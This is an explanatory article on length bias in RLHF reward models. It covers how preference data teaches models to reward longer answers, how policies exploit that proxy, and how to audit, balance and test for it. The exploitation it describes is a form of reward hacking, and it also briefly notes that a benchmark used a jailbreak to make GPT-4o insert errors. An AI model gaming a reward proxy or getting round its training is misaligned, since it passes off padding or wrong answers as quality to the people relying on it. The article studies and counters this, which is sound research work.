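# Length-balanced and length-matched preference data for training reward models

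## How preference data teaches a reward model to favour longer answers

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers while developers train the chatbot. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which someone has marked one answer as better. In many collections, the better answer is more often the longer one, so a reward model trained on them learns to reward length itself. Researchers call this length bias, meaning that the model scores answers by their length beyond what their quality warrants. Length-balanced data corrects the imbalance across a whole collection, so that for any given difference in length, the longer answer is marked better as often as worse. Length-matched data pairs answers of about the same length, so that length plays no part in the comparison.

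Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of instructions and good answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the SFT model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

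### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen (preferred) and one rejected. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into a single number, r. The data never state what number a response deserves. They state only which of two responses won, so developers need a rule that connects scores to wins. Almost all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

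P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.0 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives the chosen response a 69% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the chance falls to 31% and the loss rises to 1.17. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the chance nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

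The loss doesn't account for why a response won. Using any feature that helps predict the winner lowers the loss, and length is very easy to detect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 study of such shortcuts, suggests that length serves as a rough sign of thoroughness because thorough answers tend to be long.

A simplified case shows how a preference for longer responses in the data leads a reward model to score them higher. Imagine a reward model that scores responses by length alone, and a dataset where the two responses always differ by 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). If the longer response wins 60% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model also gives it a 60% chance of winning, which requires a score advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If it wins half the time, the best advantage is zero. Training has the same effect on a real reward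 model, but because that model also reads the text, it gives length only the weight that still helps prediction after accounting for content.

Policy training then magnifies it. The usual algorithm in the studies discussed here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the following quantity:

reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the SFT model)

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets its strength. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. It restrains the policy only weakly when β is small. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). With β at 0.04, a value from one of the experiments below, a reward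 advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by about 25,000. Training runs stop well short of that optimum, but a 60–40 preference for longer responses in the labels can still become a nearly consistent preference in the policy.

### The diagnosis of 2023

Early RLHF papers had noticed that outputs grew longer during training and mostly put this down to a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the apparent improvement was length and nothing else. They worked with Llama-7B, a small open model of that year, and three datasets whose preferences came from very different places:

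- WebGPT holds 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions, labelled by human annotators.
- Stack holds technical questions from the StackExchange sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. The study used 100,000 pairs.
- RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses with synthetic labels. A language model wrote both responses, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, and that one counts as rejected.

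For every dataset, running PPO against a reward model trained on that dataset produced a policy whose outputs were longer and received higher rewards than the SFT model's.

To separate the two, they sorted the outputs of both models into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured the change in average reward within each bucket. The average of these changes, weighted by the number of outputs per bucket, is the reward gain between outputs of similar length. On WebGPT, this gain was 0.02, or 2% of the total gain of 0.82. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

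The 2% figure needs care because PPO had lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few buckets held outputs from both models to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a policy trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, whose answers stayed closer in length to the SFT model's. In that analysis, 15% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. The exact share is uncertain, but length accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD in both analyses. Stack may have kept more of its gain partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

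Their other experiment replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a 100-token answer scores 0.64 and a 156-token answer scores 1, regardless of content. They ran PPO on this score with the usual KL penalty, then had simulated annotators (OpenAI models prompted to stand in for human judges) compare the resulting answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

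| Dataset | Mean length, SFT model → standard PPO (tokens) | Reward gain left at similar length | Win rate over SFT model, learned reward | Win rate over SFT model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

A reward model trained on thousands of human judgments did about as well as scoring answers by length alone. With 500 prompts, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

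The simulated annotators may well have preferred long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't fully explain the length-only policy's win rate. Its answers on WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the standard PPO policy's. When the researchers drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, those averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, so something besides length had improved under the length-only policy. The researchers guess that the KL penalty stops the policy from lengthening its answers in easy ways, such as repetition, and leaves it to add more description instead. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%, which is consistent with that guess.

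The longer response won only 56% to 63% of the pairs in these datasets, but the reward models depended on length far more than so mild an imbalance would suggest. Across eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through five passes of training and recorded how far the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, which means the reward model had learned almost nothing from them. Its strong predictions followed length, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly cases where it had scored a longer, rejected response higher. The reward model seems to have learned mostly from a fairly small set of easy pairs.

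In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) independently reached a similar diagnosis using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data. They scored 4,000 outputs of an SFT model and found that reward rose with length. They treat length as a confounder, a factor correlated with the qualities that annotators care about. They point out that a reward model that relies on length can do very well on held-out pairs from the same dataset, because length predicts the winner there too. The fault appears only when the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the data.

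These results come from 2023 models, and length bias isn't inevitable. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length and PPO did not lengthen the outputs, presumably because a short refusal is usually harmless. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, also found in preliminary trials that some combinations of model and dataset show no drift towards length. More recently, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using concise and verbose versions of correct answers. All five showed a length bias, but its direction varied. The oldest favoured verbosity, while several of the newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised it so heavily that a concise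 wrong answer could score higher than a verbose correct one. Such over-correction occurs with nearly every remedy.

### Padding and information

Over-correcting for length is a risk because longer answers are often better. The sample outputs that Singhal and colleagues print from their WebGPT policies include one answer that improved as it got longer and another that mostly just got longer. The first question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model named only the paper and plastic cups, while the PPO policy correctly named the iron and aluminium nails and went on to discuss the other options. The second question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory, while the PPO policy gave a long, rambling paragraph about discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter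 of choice and comfort.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of length and quality, using GPT-4 as the judge. They split a response's quality into desirability, which includes properties such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response, which generally grows with length. GPT-4 preferred original answers to versions that repeated the same text three times, which were longer but contained no more information. It also preferred answers written to be detailed over ordinary ones, and ordinary ones over concise ones. The judge was therefore responding to content that usually comes with length, though the experiment doesn't show whether human readers would have wanted the extra detail.

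A judge can also respond to both length and quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models as evaluators, paired each base answer with a version padded with words that added no substance, and separately paired complete answers with truncated ones. A judge that responds only to length would pick the longer text in both tests, while one that responds to quality has reason to do so only when the shorter text is incomplete. Three of the five judges leaned towards the padded versions and also picked the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. These were AI judges, not reward models, but if a reward model had the same mixture, a remedy would have to remove its preference for length and keep its preference for quality.

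According to Lambert, RLHF lengthens answers because average users often prefer full answers to terse ones. The length people want also depends on the question. Bu and colleagues expect readers to want a fuller answer to a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, but only a direct reply to a question about what makes garlic spicy. They argue that treating length identically across prompts causes over-correction. In their tests, a reward model trained on length-balanced data misjudged 44% of the pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, up from 19% without balancing. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because any model that stops using length will misjudge some pairs it would have got right just by favouring the longer answer, but some of the longer answers it misjudged presumably deserved to win.

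Ordinary preference data can't show whether people prefer a longer answer for its length or its content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, point out that content and length vary together in naturally occurring responses, so comparing such responses can't isolate the effect of either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares ways of assessing the quality of written work. In 99.3% of its original human comparisons, the output constructed to be better was also longer, so a preference for quality looks just like a preference for length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a debiasing method, acknowledges that the right correlation between length and human preference may not be zero, so even the target for debiasing is open to dispute.

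Developers can penalise length in the reward score or the training objective without changing the data, but a uniform penalty treats useful and useless words alike. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted such a penalty during policy training, the answers got shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Changing the data acts earlier, on the comparisons from which the reward model learns how much to value length. However, Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting any single bias may push the policy towards another.

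## Measuring length in a preference dataset and choosing what to balance

Before developers change any pairs, they need to know how often the longer response is preferred, and whether that varies with the size of the length gap or the kind of prompt. This is mostly a matter of counting. Deciding what to balance is harder, because researchers call several conditions "balanced", and a reward model trained on a dataset that meets one of them can still learn to favour longer responses.

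### Choosing a unit

Studies measure length in tokens, words or characters. Singhal and colleagues counted tokens, as did Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, a paper on training the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. Reward models process text as tokens, and developers usually set a policy's length limit in tokens too. But different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so counts from two studies aren't strictly comparable. Word and character counts avoid that problem. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) count any run of characters between spaces as a word, which suits English but would count a whole Chinese sentence as one word.

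Whether length is counted in characters or words may matter little for measuring how often the longer response wins overall. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) audited 155,577 pairs from Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two chatbots. The chosen response was shorter in 40.3% of pairs by characters and 40.1% by words. The two counts could differ more on answers full of code or tables, where a few words can take up many characters.

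Length measurements also depend on which text the auditor counts. Driss and colleagues counted the full responses before any truncation, which is closest to what the voters read, but a reward model with an input limit may receive less. When Wang and colleagues processed Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public collection of 77,012 pairs used to train many open reward models, truncation cut off 2,504 pairs before the end of the prompt, which left the chosen and rejected texts identical. Counting the original text would still show a length difference in most of these pairs, though a reward model can learn nothing from them. If truncation affects many pairs, it's worth measuring length both before and after it.

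### The longer-wins rate

Singhal and colleagues calculated the longer-wins rate as the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. Pairs of equal length need a convention. Driss and colleagues kept them in the total, so their 40.3% means the longer response won at most 59.7% of pairs. Such pairs are usually rare. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) report in *BA-DPO* that the two responses differ in word count 99.5% of the time in MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons with four human judgments each. Judgments that expressed no preference were much more common, at 26% of the MultiPref total, and Ferrara and colleagues dropped them.

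| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer-wins rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% |
| Stack | Upvotes on StackExchange | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Synthetic labels | 63.1% |
| Arena (155,577 pairs) | Votes by the site's users | Just under 60% |
| MultiPref, only where one response has at least 1.5 times the words of the other | Crowd workers and experts | 73% |

The MultiPref figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it leaves out the pairs closest in length.

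A rate measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of up to 50/√n percentage points. For WebGPT's 19,600 pairs, that is about 0.4 points, so 55.7% is many standard errors above 50%. With a sample of 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, and the same rate could easily be due to chance.

Figures for the data behind current models are scarce. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still cite the 56–63% range from Singhal and colleagues for open preference datasets, and the Arena pairs fall inside it. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly annotators favour a trait. For verbosity, the score was 0.34 in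 MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM, another collection of human feedback, and 0.16 in general Arena data. These scores aren't longer-wins rates, but they suggest that the preference for verbose answers is about twice as strong in MultiPref as on Arena.

A high longer-wins rate doesn't prove that annotators were biased toward length, because the longer responses may have been better. In *JudgmentBench*, the output constructed to be better was almost always the longer one. People chose it 66.9% of the time, so the longer-wins rate was also about 67%. To test length separately, the researchers generated new outputs that reversed which of the two was longer and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. They caution that this can't fully isolate length, because regenerating an output to reach a word count may also change its quality.

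### How the rate changes with the length gap

The next step is to sort the pairs by length gap, divide them into groups and calculate how often the longer response wins in each group. Every group needs enough pairs for a reliable estimate.

Ferrara and colleagues report MultiPref's imbalance at four thresholds, which is enough to reconstruct part of this curve. They measure the gap as a ratio of word counts and the imbalance in log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses for the longer response. Converted to percentages, the longer response won 71% of judgments where it had at least 1.25 times the words, 73% at 1.5 times, and 74% at both 2 and 3 times. Ferrara and colleagues describe the estimate as stable across thresholds. But each group contains all the ones after it, which smooths out the differences. Subtracting each group from the one before gives separate bands:

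- From 1.25 to 1.5 times the words, the longer response won about 65%.
- From 1.5 to 2 times, it won about 71%.
- Above 2 times, it won about 74%.

The preference for longer responses therefore strengthens as the length gap widens, then levels off. The remaining 27% of judgments compare responses whose lengths differ by a factor of less than 1.25. If those split evenly, the longer response would win about 66% of all MultiPref judgments.

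Length ratios and absolute length differences group pairs differently. A pair of 15- and 10-word answers has the same ratio as a pair of 600- and 400-word answers, but the differences are 5 and 200 words. Singhal et al. and Hou et al. both balanced their data by absolute difference in tokens. Data balanced on one measure may be unbalanced on the other, so an auditor should plot both.

Some studies summarize the relationship between length and preference in one number. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calculates the correlation between the difference in token counts and the human preference label for 2,500 Skywork pairs. Unlike the longer-wins rate, the correlation gives more weight to pairs with large length gaps. It can still be near zero when longer responses win at some gap sizes and lose at others, so it doesn't replace the plot.

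### Four meanings of balance

Let d be the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one. It is positive when the longer response wins and negative when it loses. Four targets are easy to confuse:

- Equal average lengths: the mean of d is zero.
- An overall longer-wins rate of 50%: d is positive as often as it is negative.
- Balance at every gap size: for any gap g, d equals +g as often as −g. This is what length-balanced data means here.
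- Length-matched pairs: d is close to zero in every pair.

Chosen and rejected responses can have the same average length even when the longer response usually wins. For example, the averages are equal if the longer response wins nine pairs out of ten by 10 tokens each and loses the tenth by 90 tokens. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference between the average lengths of preferred and unpreferred responses and concluded that its feedback data was unbiased towards longer ones, but the averages alone don't support that conclusion. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports similarly close averages, 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, but it also plots the individual differences and finds them centred just above zero. The plot is better evidence because it would reveal a pattern like the one in the ten-pair example.

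Balance at every gap size guarantees both of the weaker conditions. If each pair whose preferred response is g tokens longer is matched by one whose preferred response is g tokens shorter, the length differences cancel and the longer response wins exactly half the time. The weaker conditions don't guarantee balance at every gap size. Few pairs share the same gap, so developers balance within ranges of gap sizes. Singhal and colleagues used ranges 10 tokens wide. Hou and colleagues report that narrower ranges reduce length bias more, presumably because a wide range can contain short gaps at which the longer response mostly loses and long gaps at which it mostly wins.

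The other three targets are properties of a whole collection, but length matching applies to each pair separately. Few pairs in existing datasets are matched unless the data was built that way. In Skywork, 17,029 (23%) of the 74,508 pairs left after Wang and colleagues removed the truncated ones have responses within 30 words of each other. By contrast, the two responses in each pair of *VaPR* (2025), a preference dataset for models that read both images and text, differ by 3 tokens on average, against 15 to 27 in the four earlier datasets it compares. The right tolerance depends on the task. Thirty words hardly matter between two essays but could be most of the difference between two short answers. *VaPR* accordingly separates short-form tasks, such as answering a question about an image, from long-form ones, such as writing a caption, when it reports how often the chosen response is longer.

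Length-matched pairs needn't have a longer-wins rate of 50%. If the longer response won 60% of pairs whose lengths differed by at most five tokens, a reward model could in principle use that pattern, but it would have to detect very small differences in length.

### A dataset that is balanced only in total

Consider a constructed dataset of 1,400 pairs, in which the gap is either small or large:

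| Length gap | Longer response wins | Longer response loses | Longer-wins rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 500 | 37.5% |
| Large | 400 | 200 | 66.7% |
| All pairs | 700 | 700 | 50% |

When the length gap is large, the longer response wins twice as often as it loses, so checking only the bottom row would wrongly suggest that this dataset needs no correction.

The effect on a reward model depends on the sizes of the gaps. Suppose the small gaps are all 20 tokens and the large ones all 200. The chosen responses are then about 26 tokens longer on average, so the dataset also fails the test of equal averages. A reward model that can only add a fixed amount of reward per token would minimize its Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs by adding about 0.003 per token. A response 200 tokens longer than the other would then score 0.61 higher, which corresponds to a 65% chance of being preferred.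 The 500 small-gap pairs in which the longer response was rejected do little to prevent this, because a 20-token gap changes the score by only 0.06. A real reward model can use length in more complicated ways, but it can also lower its loss by favouring the longer response when the gap is large.

Large length gaps matter most during policy training. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, PPO lengthened WebGPT answers by 130 tokens on average, and a reward model trained on data like this would have rewarded that increase. Balancing the example at both gap sizes would mean removing 400 pairs.

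### Imbalance within one kind of prompt

A dataset can be balanced at every gap size and still be unbalanced within each type of prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for explanations, and the longer response wins 70% of those pairs. The other half ask for simple facts, and the longer response wins 30% of those. If both halves have the same mix of gap sizes, the longer response wins half the time at every gap size, and the dataset passes the first three tests.

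A reward model scores each response in the context of its prompt, so it can learn to reward length in explanations and penalise it in factual answers. These tendencies don't cancel out during policy training, because the scores only shift probability among responses to the same prompt. The policy would learn to write longer explanations and shorter factual answers.

In real datasets, the preference for length can differ between subsets. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examines preference pairs tailored to different kinds of user. Over the whole dataset the length differences centre close to zero, but the pairs written for professors of AI clearly favour longer responses, perhaps because the model that generated the data associates professors with wanting as much detail as possible. Skywork combines seven source datasets that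 also differ, and a single rate for Skywork averages over those differences. In 29% of the pairs from WildGuard, a long answer beats a short refusal, whereas OffsetBias, built to counter stylistic bias, contains pairs in which a brief, direct answer beats a much longer one.

The last step of the audit is to repeat the earlier steps for each data source and each type of prompt. Many collections record the source of every pair, as Skywork does, but a person or language model usually has to classify the prompts by type first. Finer divisions leave fewer pairs in each group, so some apparent imbalances will be due to chance.

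A length imbalance within one group may reflect a real preference. People may well want longer explanations, as Bu and colleagues argue, and balancing those prompts so that the longer response wins half the time would discard that preference along with any bias. Before balancing a group, it makes sense to read a sample of its pairs and check whether the longer responses won because they contained more of what the prompt asked for.

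The audit also has to cover the data that will train the reward model, since selecting pairs for other reasons can change how often the shorter response wins. Driss and colleagues tested methods that estimate how much each training pair would help on mathematics, science and coding questions, and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. When one method, TracIn, kept the top 10% of the Arena pairs, the share in which the shorter response had won rose from 40% to 81%. Another method, based on influence functions, raised it to 57%, while a random 10% left it at 40%. When the two methods kept 90% of the pairs, the share was between 41% and 42%.

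## Building test sets split by length

Developers usually test a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. This test can mislead them after they change the training data. Held-out pairs usually share the original data's length imbalance, so a reward model that stops favouring longer responses scores lower. When Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies for length bias, all but one lowered held-out accuracy, including many that had reduced the correlation between length and reward. Overall accuracy alone can't show whether it fell because the model relies less on length or because it judges content less well.

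A test set split by length can separate the two, and developers should build it before changing the training data. Setting the test prompts aside first keeps them out of training and lets developers compare the old and new reward models on the same pairs. If they design the test afterwards, they may unintentionally choose the version that makes their remedy look best.

The longer response was chosen in 63% of RLCD pairs, so a scorer that always picks the response with more words would get 63% accuracy, not far below some real reward models. But its accuracy would be 100% on pairs where the longer response was chosen and 0% on pairs where the shorter one was.

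Real reward models are less extreme. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the test pairs, and compare a model that leans on length with one that doesn't:

| | Longer response chosen (60% of pairs) | Shorter response chosen (40% of pairs) | All pairs | Plain average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that leans on length | 85% | 47.5% | 70% | 66.25% |
| Model that ignores length | 66.25% | 66.25% | 66.25% | 66.25% |

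The model that ignores length appears to be 3.75 points worse. If the test set contained equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the two models would tie, so the apparent loss comes wholly from the imbalance. In general, if w is the longer-wins rate:

overall accuracy = average of the two groups + (w − 0.5) × (accuracy when longer is chosen − accuracy when shorter is chosen)

Here the last term is 0.1 × 37.5, or 3.75 points. This is the accuracy a model gains on an imbalanced test set by relying on length. The gain is valid if the aim is to predict what these annotators would choose from similar pairs, but it doesn't measure how well the model judges content.

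### Splitting an existing test set

The easiest design requires no new data. Developers measure both responses in each held-out pair and report accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. These are the longer-chosen and shorter-chosen halves, although they are rarely the same size. Pairs whose responses are equal in length form a small third group.

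*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses this split to evaluate its own method, FiMi-RM, which fits a curve relating reward to length and then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with it. The test set has about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, and the chosen response is longer in 58% of them. The experiment compares FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, with a fixed penalty per token, and with ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality. The table adds the plain average of the two halves:

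| Base model and method | All pairs | Longer-chosen half | Shorter-chosen half | Average of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
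| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |

On Qwen, FiMi-RM has the lowest overall accuracy of the four but the highest average across the halves. All the gaps in those two columns are under one point, so chance could account for either ranking. FiMi-RM's accuracy changed much more within each half, falling 7 points where the longer response was chosen and rising 9 where the shorter one was. On Gemma, the ordinary reward model scored slightly below chance on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. FiMi-RM raised overall accuracy on Gemma by only 0.9 points but raised the average of the halves by 3.5.

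The overall figures are all about half a point lower than a 58–42 weighted average of the two halves. Pairs whose two responses are equally long, which belong to neither half, probably explain the difference. A developer should state how many of these pairs there are and how the test scores them.

An important weakness of the split is that the two halves contain different prompts, written by different people and answered in different ways, so one half may be harder than the other. A difference in accuracy between them could reflect length bias, difficulty or both. Comparing the same two halves before and after a remedy largely avoids this problem, because the difficulty of each half stays fixed. Dividing each half further by the size of the length gap also helps, because if length drives the errors, accuracy should fall as the gap widens in the half where the chosen response is shorter.

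### Rewriting each response in several styles

A more controlled design keeps the prompt and the underlying answer fixed and changes only the length. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built such a benchmark from four domains: chat, code, mathematics and safety. They began with one correct and one incorrect response to each prompt, produced differently in each domain:

- For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's training, to make it insert factual errors into its own answers. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the altered version was wrong.
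- For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times. Unit tests or known answers identified one correct and one incorrect attempt.
- For safety, the correct response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that merely sounds alarming. The incorrect response does the opposite.

These first responses were mostly detailed and formatted with Markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o rewrote each one without the formatting, then summarised the plain version to make a concise one. That gives three versions of the correct response and three of the incorrect response, or nine comparisons per prompt:

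| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one. The reverse is true in the Hard comparisons, and in the Normal comparisons both responses have the same style. A model that always chose the longer response would get nearly everything right on Easy and nearly everything wrong on Hard. Most of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested scored below 50% on Hard.

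One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

Easy and Hard carry equal weight in the overall RM-Bench score, so a reward model doesn't raise its score by relying on style. Opposite changes on the two splits can also cancel out. After Wang and colleagues reweighted their training pairs, accuracy fell by 14.0 points on Easy and rose by 14.2 on Hard, but the overall score changed by only 0.4. Studies that use RM-Bench to examine length should therefore report accuracy on each split.

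The average lengths also show how closely the benchmark controls length in each domain. In this table, each cell gives the chosen response first and the rejected one second, in tokens:

| Domain | Prompts | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
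| Code | 228 | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

The Normal comparisons match style, but they don't always match length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer on average than the detailed correct ones, so a length-biased model scores lower there too. The length gap in the Hard comparisons also varies by domain. The detailed wrong answer is about ten times as long as the concise correct one in chat, but only about 24% longer in code. A reward model could therefore do better on Hard code than on Hard chat just because the length gap is smaller.

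Length and formatting also change together in most of the off-diagonal comparisons. To study length separately, developers can compare two cells of the grid: the concise correct answer against the detailed wrong one, and the detailed correct answer against the concise wrong one. Neither cell involves Markdown, so the gap between them measures length bias more cleanly than the gap between Easy and Hard.

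Rewriting may also change what an answer says. GPT-4o was told to remove the Markdown without altering the content, yet the correct safety responses shrank from 385 tokens to 172. Formatting marks are unlikely to account for more than half of a response, so some content was probably removed too. Summarising a chat answer from 351 tokens to 40 removes most of its detail, and a reader might reasonably prefer the fuller version if both were correct. In the Hard comparisons, the fuller version contains an error, which is a reason to reject it, but some readers might still find it more useful if the error is small. A summary might also omit the error that made a response wrong, leaving a correct answer labelled as wrong.

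Developers who copy this design should therefore check the rewritten versions as carefully as the originals. For code and mathematics, they can rerun the unit tests or recheck the final answers. For chat, someone has to read each concise wrong answer and confirm that the error is still there.

### Test pairs of matched length

A third design keeps only length-matched test pairs, so a scorer that counts words has almost nothing to go on and gets about 50%.

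Accuracy on length-matched pairs measures how well a reward model judges content when length can't help or hurt. It can't reveal a length bias, because a biased model and an unbiased one can do equally well when the responses don't differ in length. Matched pairs therefore work best alongside the split into longer-chosen and shorter-chosen halves. If a remedy narrows the accuracy gap between the halves and leaves accuracy on matched pairs unchanged, it has probably removed the model's reliance on length and little else. If accuracy on matched pairs falls too, the remedy has damaged the model's judgment of content, perhaps because it removed too much training data.

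Strict length matching can leave few pairs, as in *reWordBench* (2025). It compares two reward models by having a language model judge the responses they lead to, some of them picked by best-of-n sampling (drawing n responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest). To check that the judge wasn't just rewarding length, the researchers kept only pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens and dropped identical responses, which left 100 to 250 pairs per setting. The responses from their preferred reward model won 58%, 57% and 52% of these in three settings. The 95% confidence interval around 58% runs from about 52% to 64% with 250 pairs, and from about 48% to 68% with 100. The 52% result is consistent with a tie at either size.

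A fixed tolerance of three tokens also favours short answers, since two 600-token essays will rarely match that closely. A proportional tolerance, such as 5% of the longer response, keeps more long answers. Developers should compare the matched pairs with the full test set by prompt type and average length. If most of the matched pairs are one-line answers, they provide little evidence of how the reward model handles essays.

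Another way to get matched pairs is to make a small change that turns a right answer into a wrong one, as in the Schrödinger example. This allows a much closer length match for answers of any length, but the errors may be unlike those a policy makes by itself.

### Length in RewardBench and its successor

The two most prominent general benchmarks for reward models are only partly useful here. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. One subset, AlpacaEval Length, is meant to control for length by pairing chosen responses from Llama 2 Chat 70B with rejected ones from the weaker Guanaco 13B. The two models' responses average 1,790 and 1,774 characters, respectively.

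That matches the average response lengths of the two models, but the responses within a pair can still differ in length. The subset has only 95 pairs, and the two models differ greatly in quality. Llama 2 won 93% of comparisons against a common reference, while Guanaco won 53%. A reward model could do well on this subset and still strongly favour longer responses when the responses are closer in quality.

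RewardBench contains a better length-matched test, though it wasn't designed as one. Each of its 984 code pairs contains a working program and a buggy version, and according to Lambert and colleagues the two often differ by one or two tokens. These pairs are useful for checking whether a remedy for length bias has harmed a reward model's ability to spot bugs, but they don't test how it judges prose.

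In 490 of the safety pairs, the chosen response is a refusal or another harmless reply to a dangerous request. In the other 250, a full answer should beat an unnecessary refusal. Refusals are usually short, so a reward model that prefers long answers would tend to do worse on the first group and better on the second.

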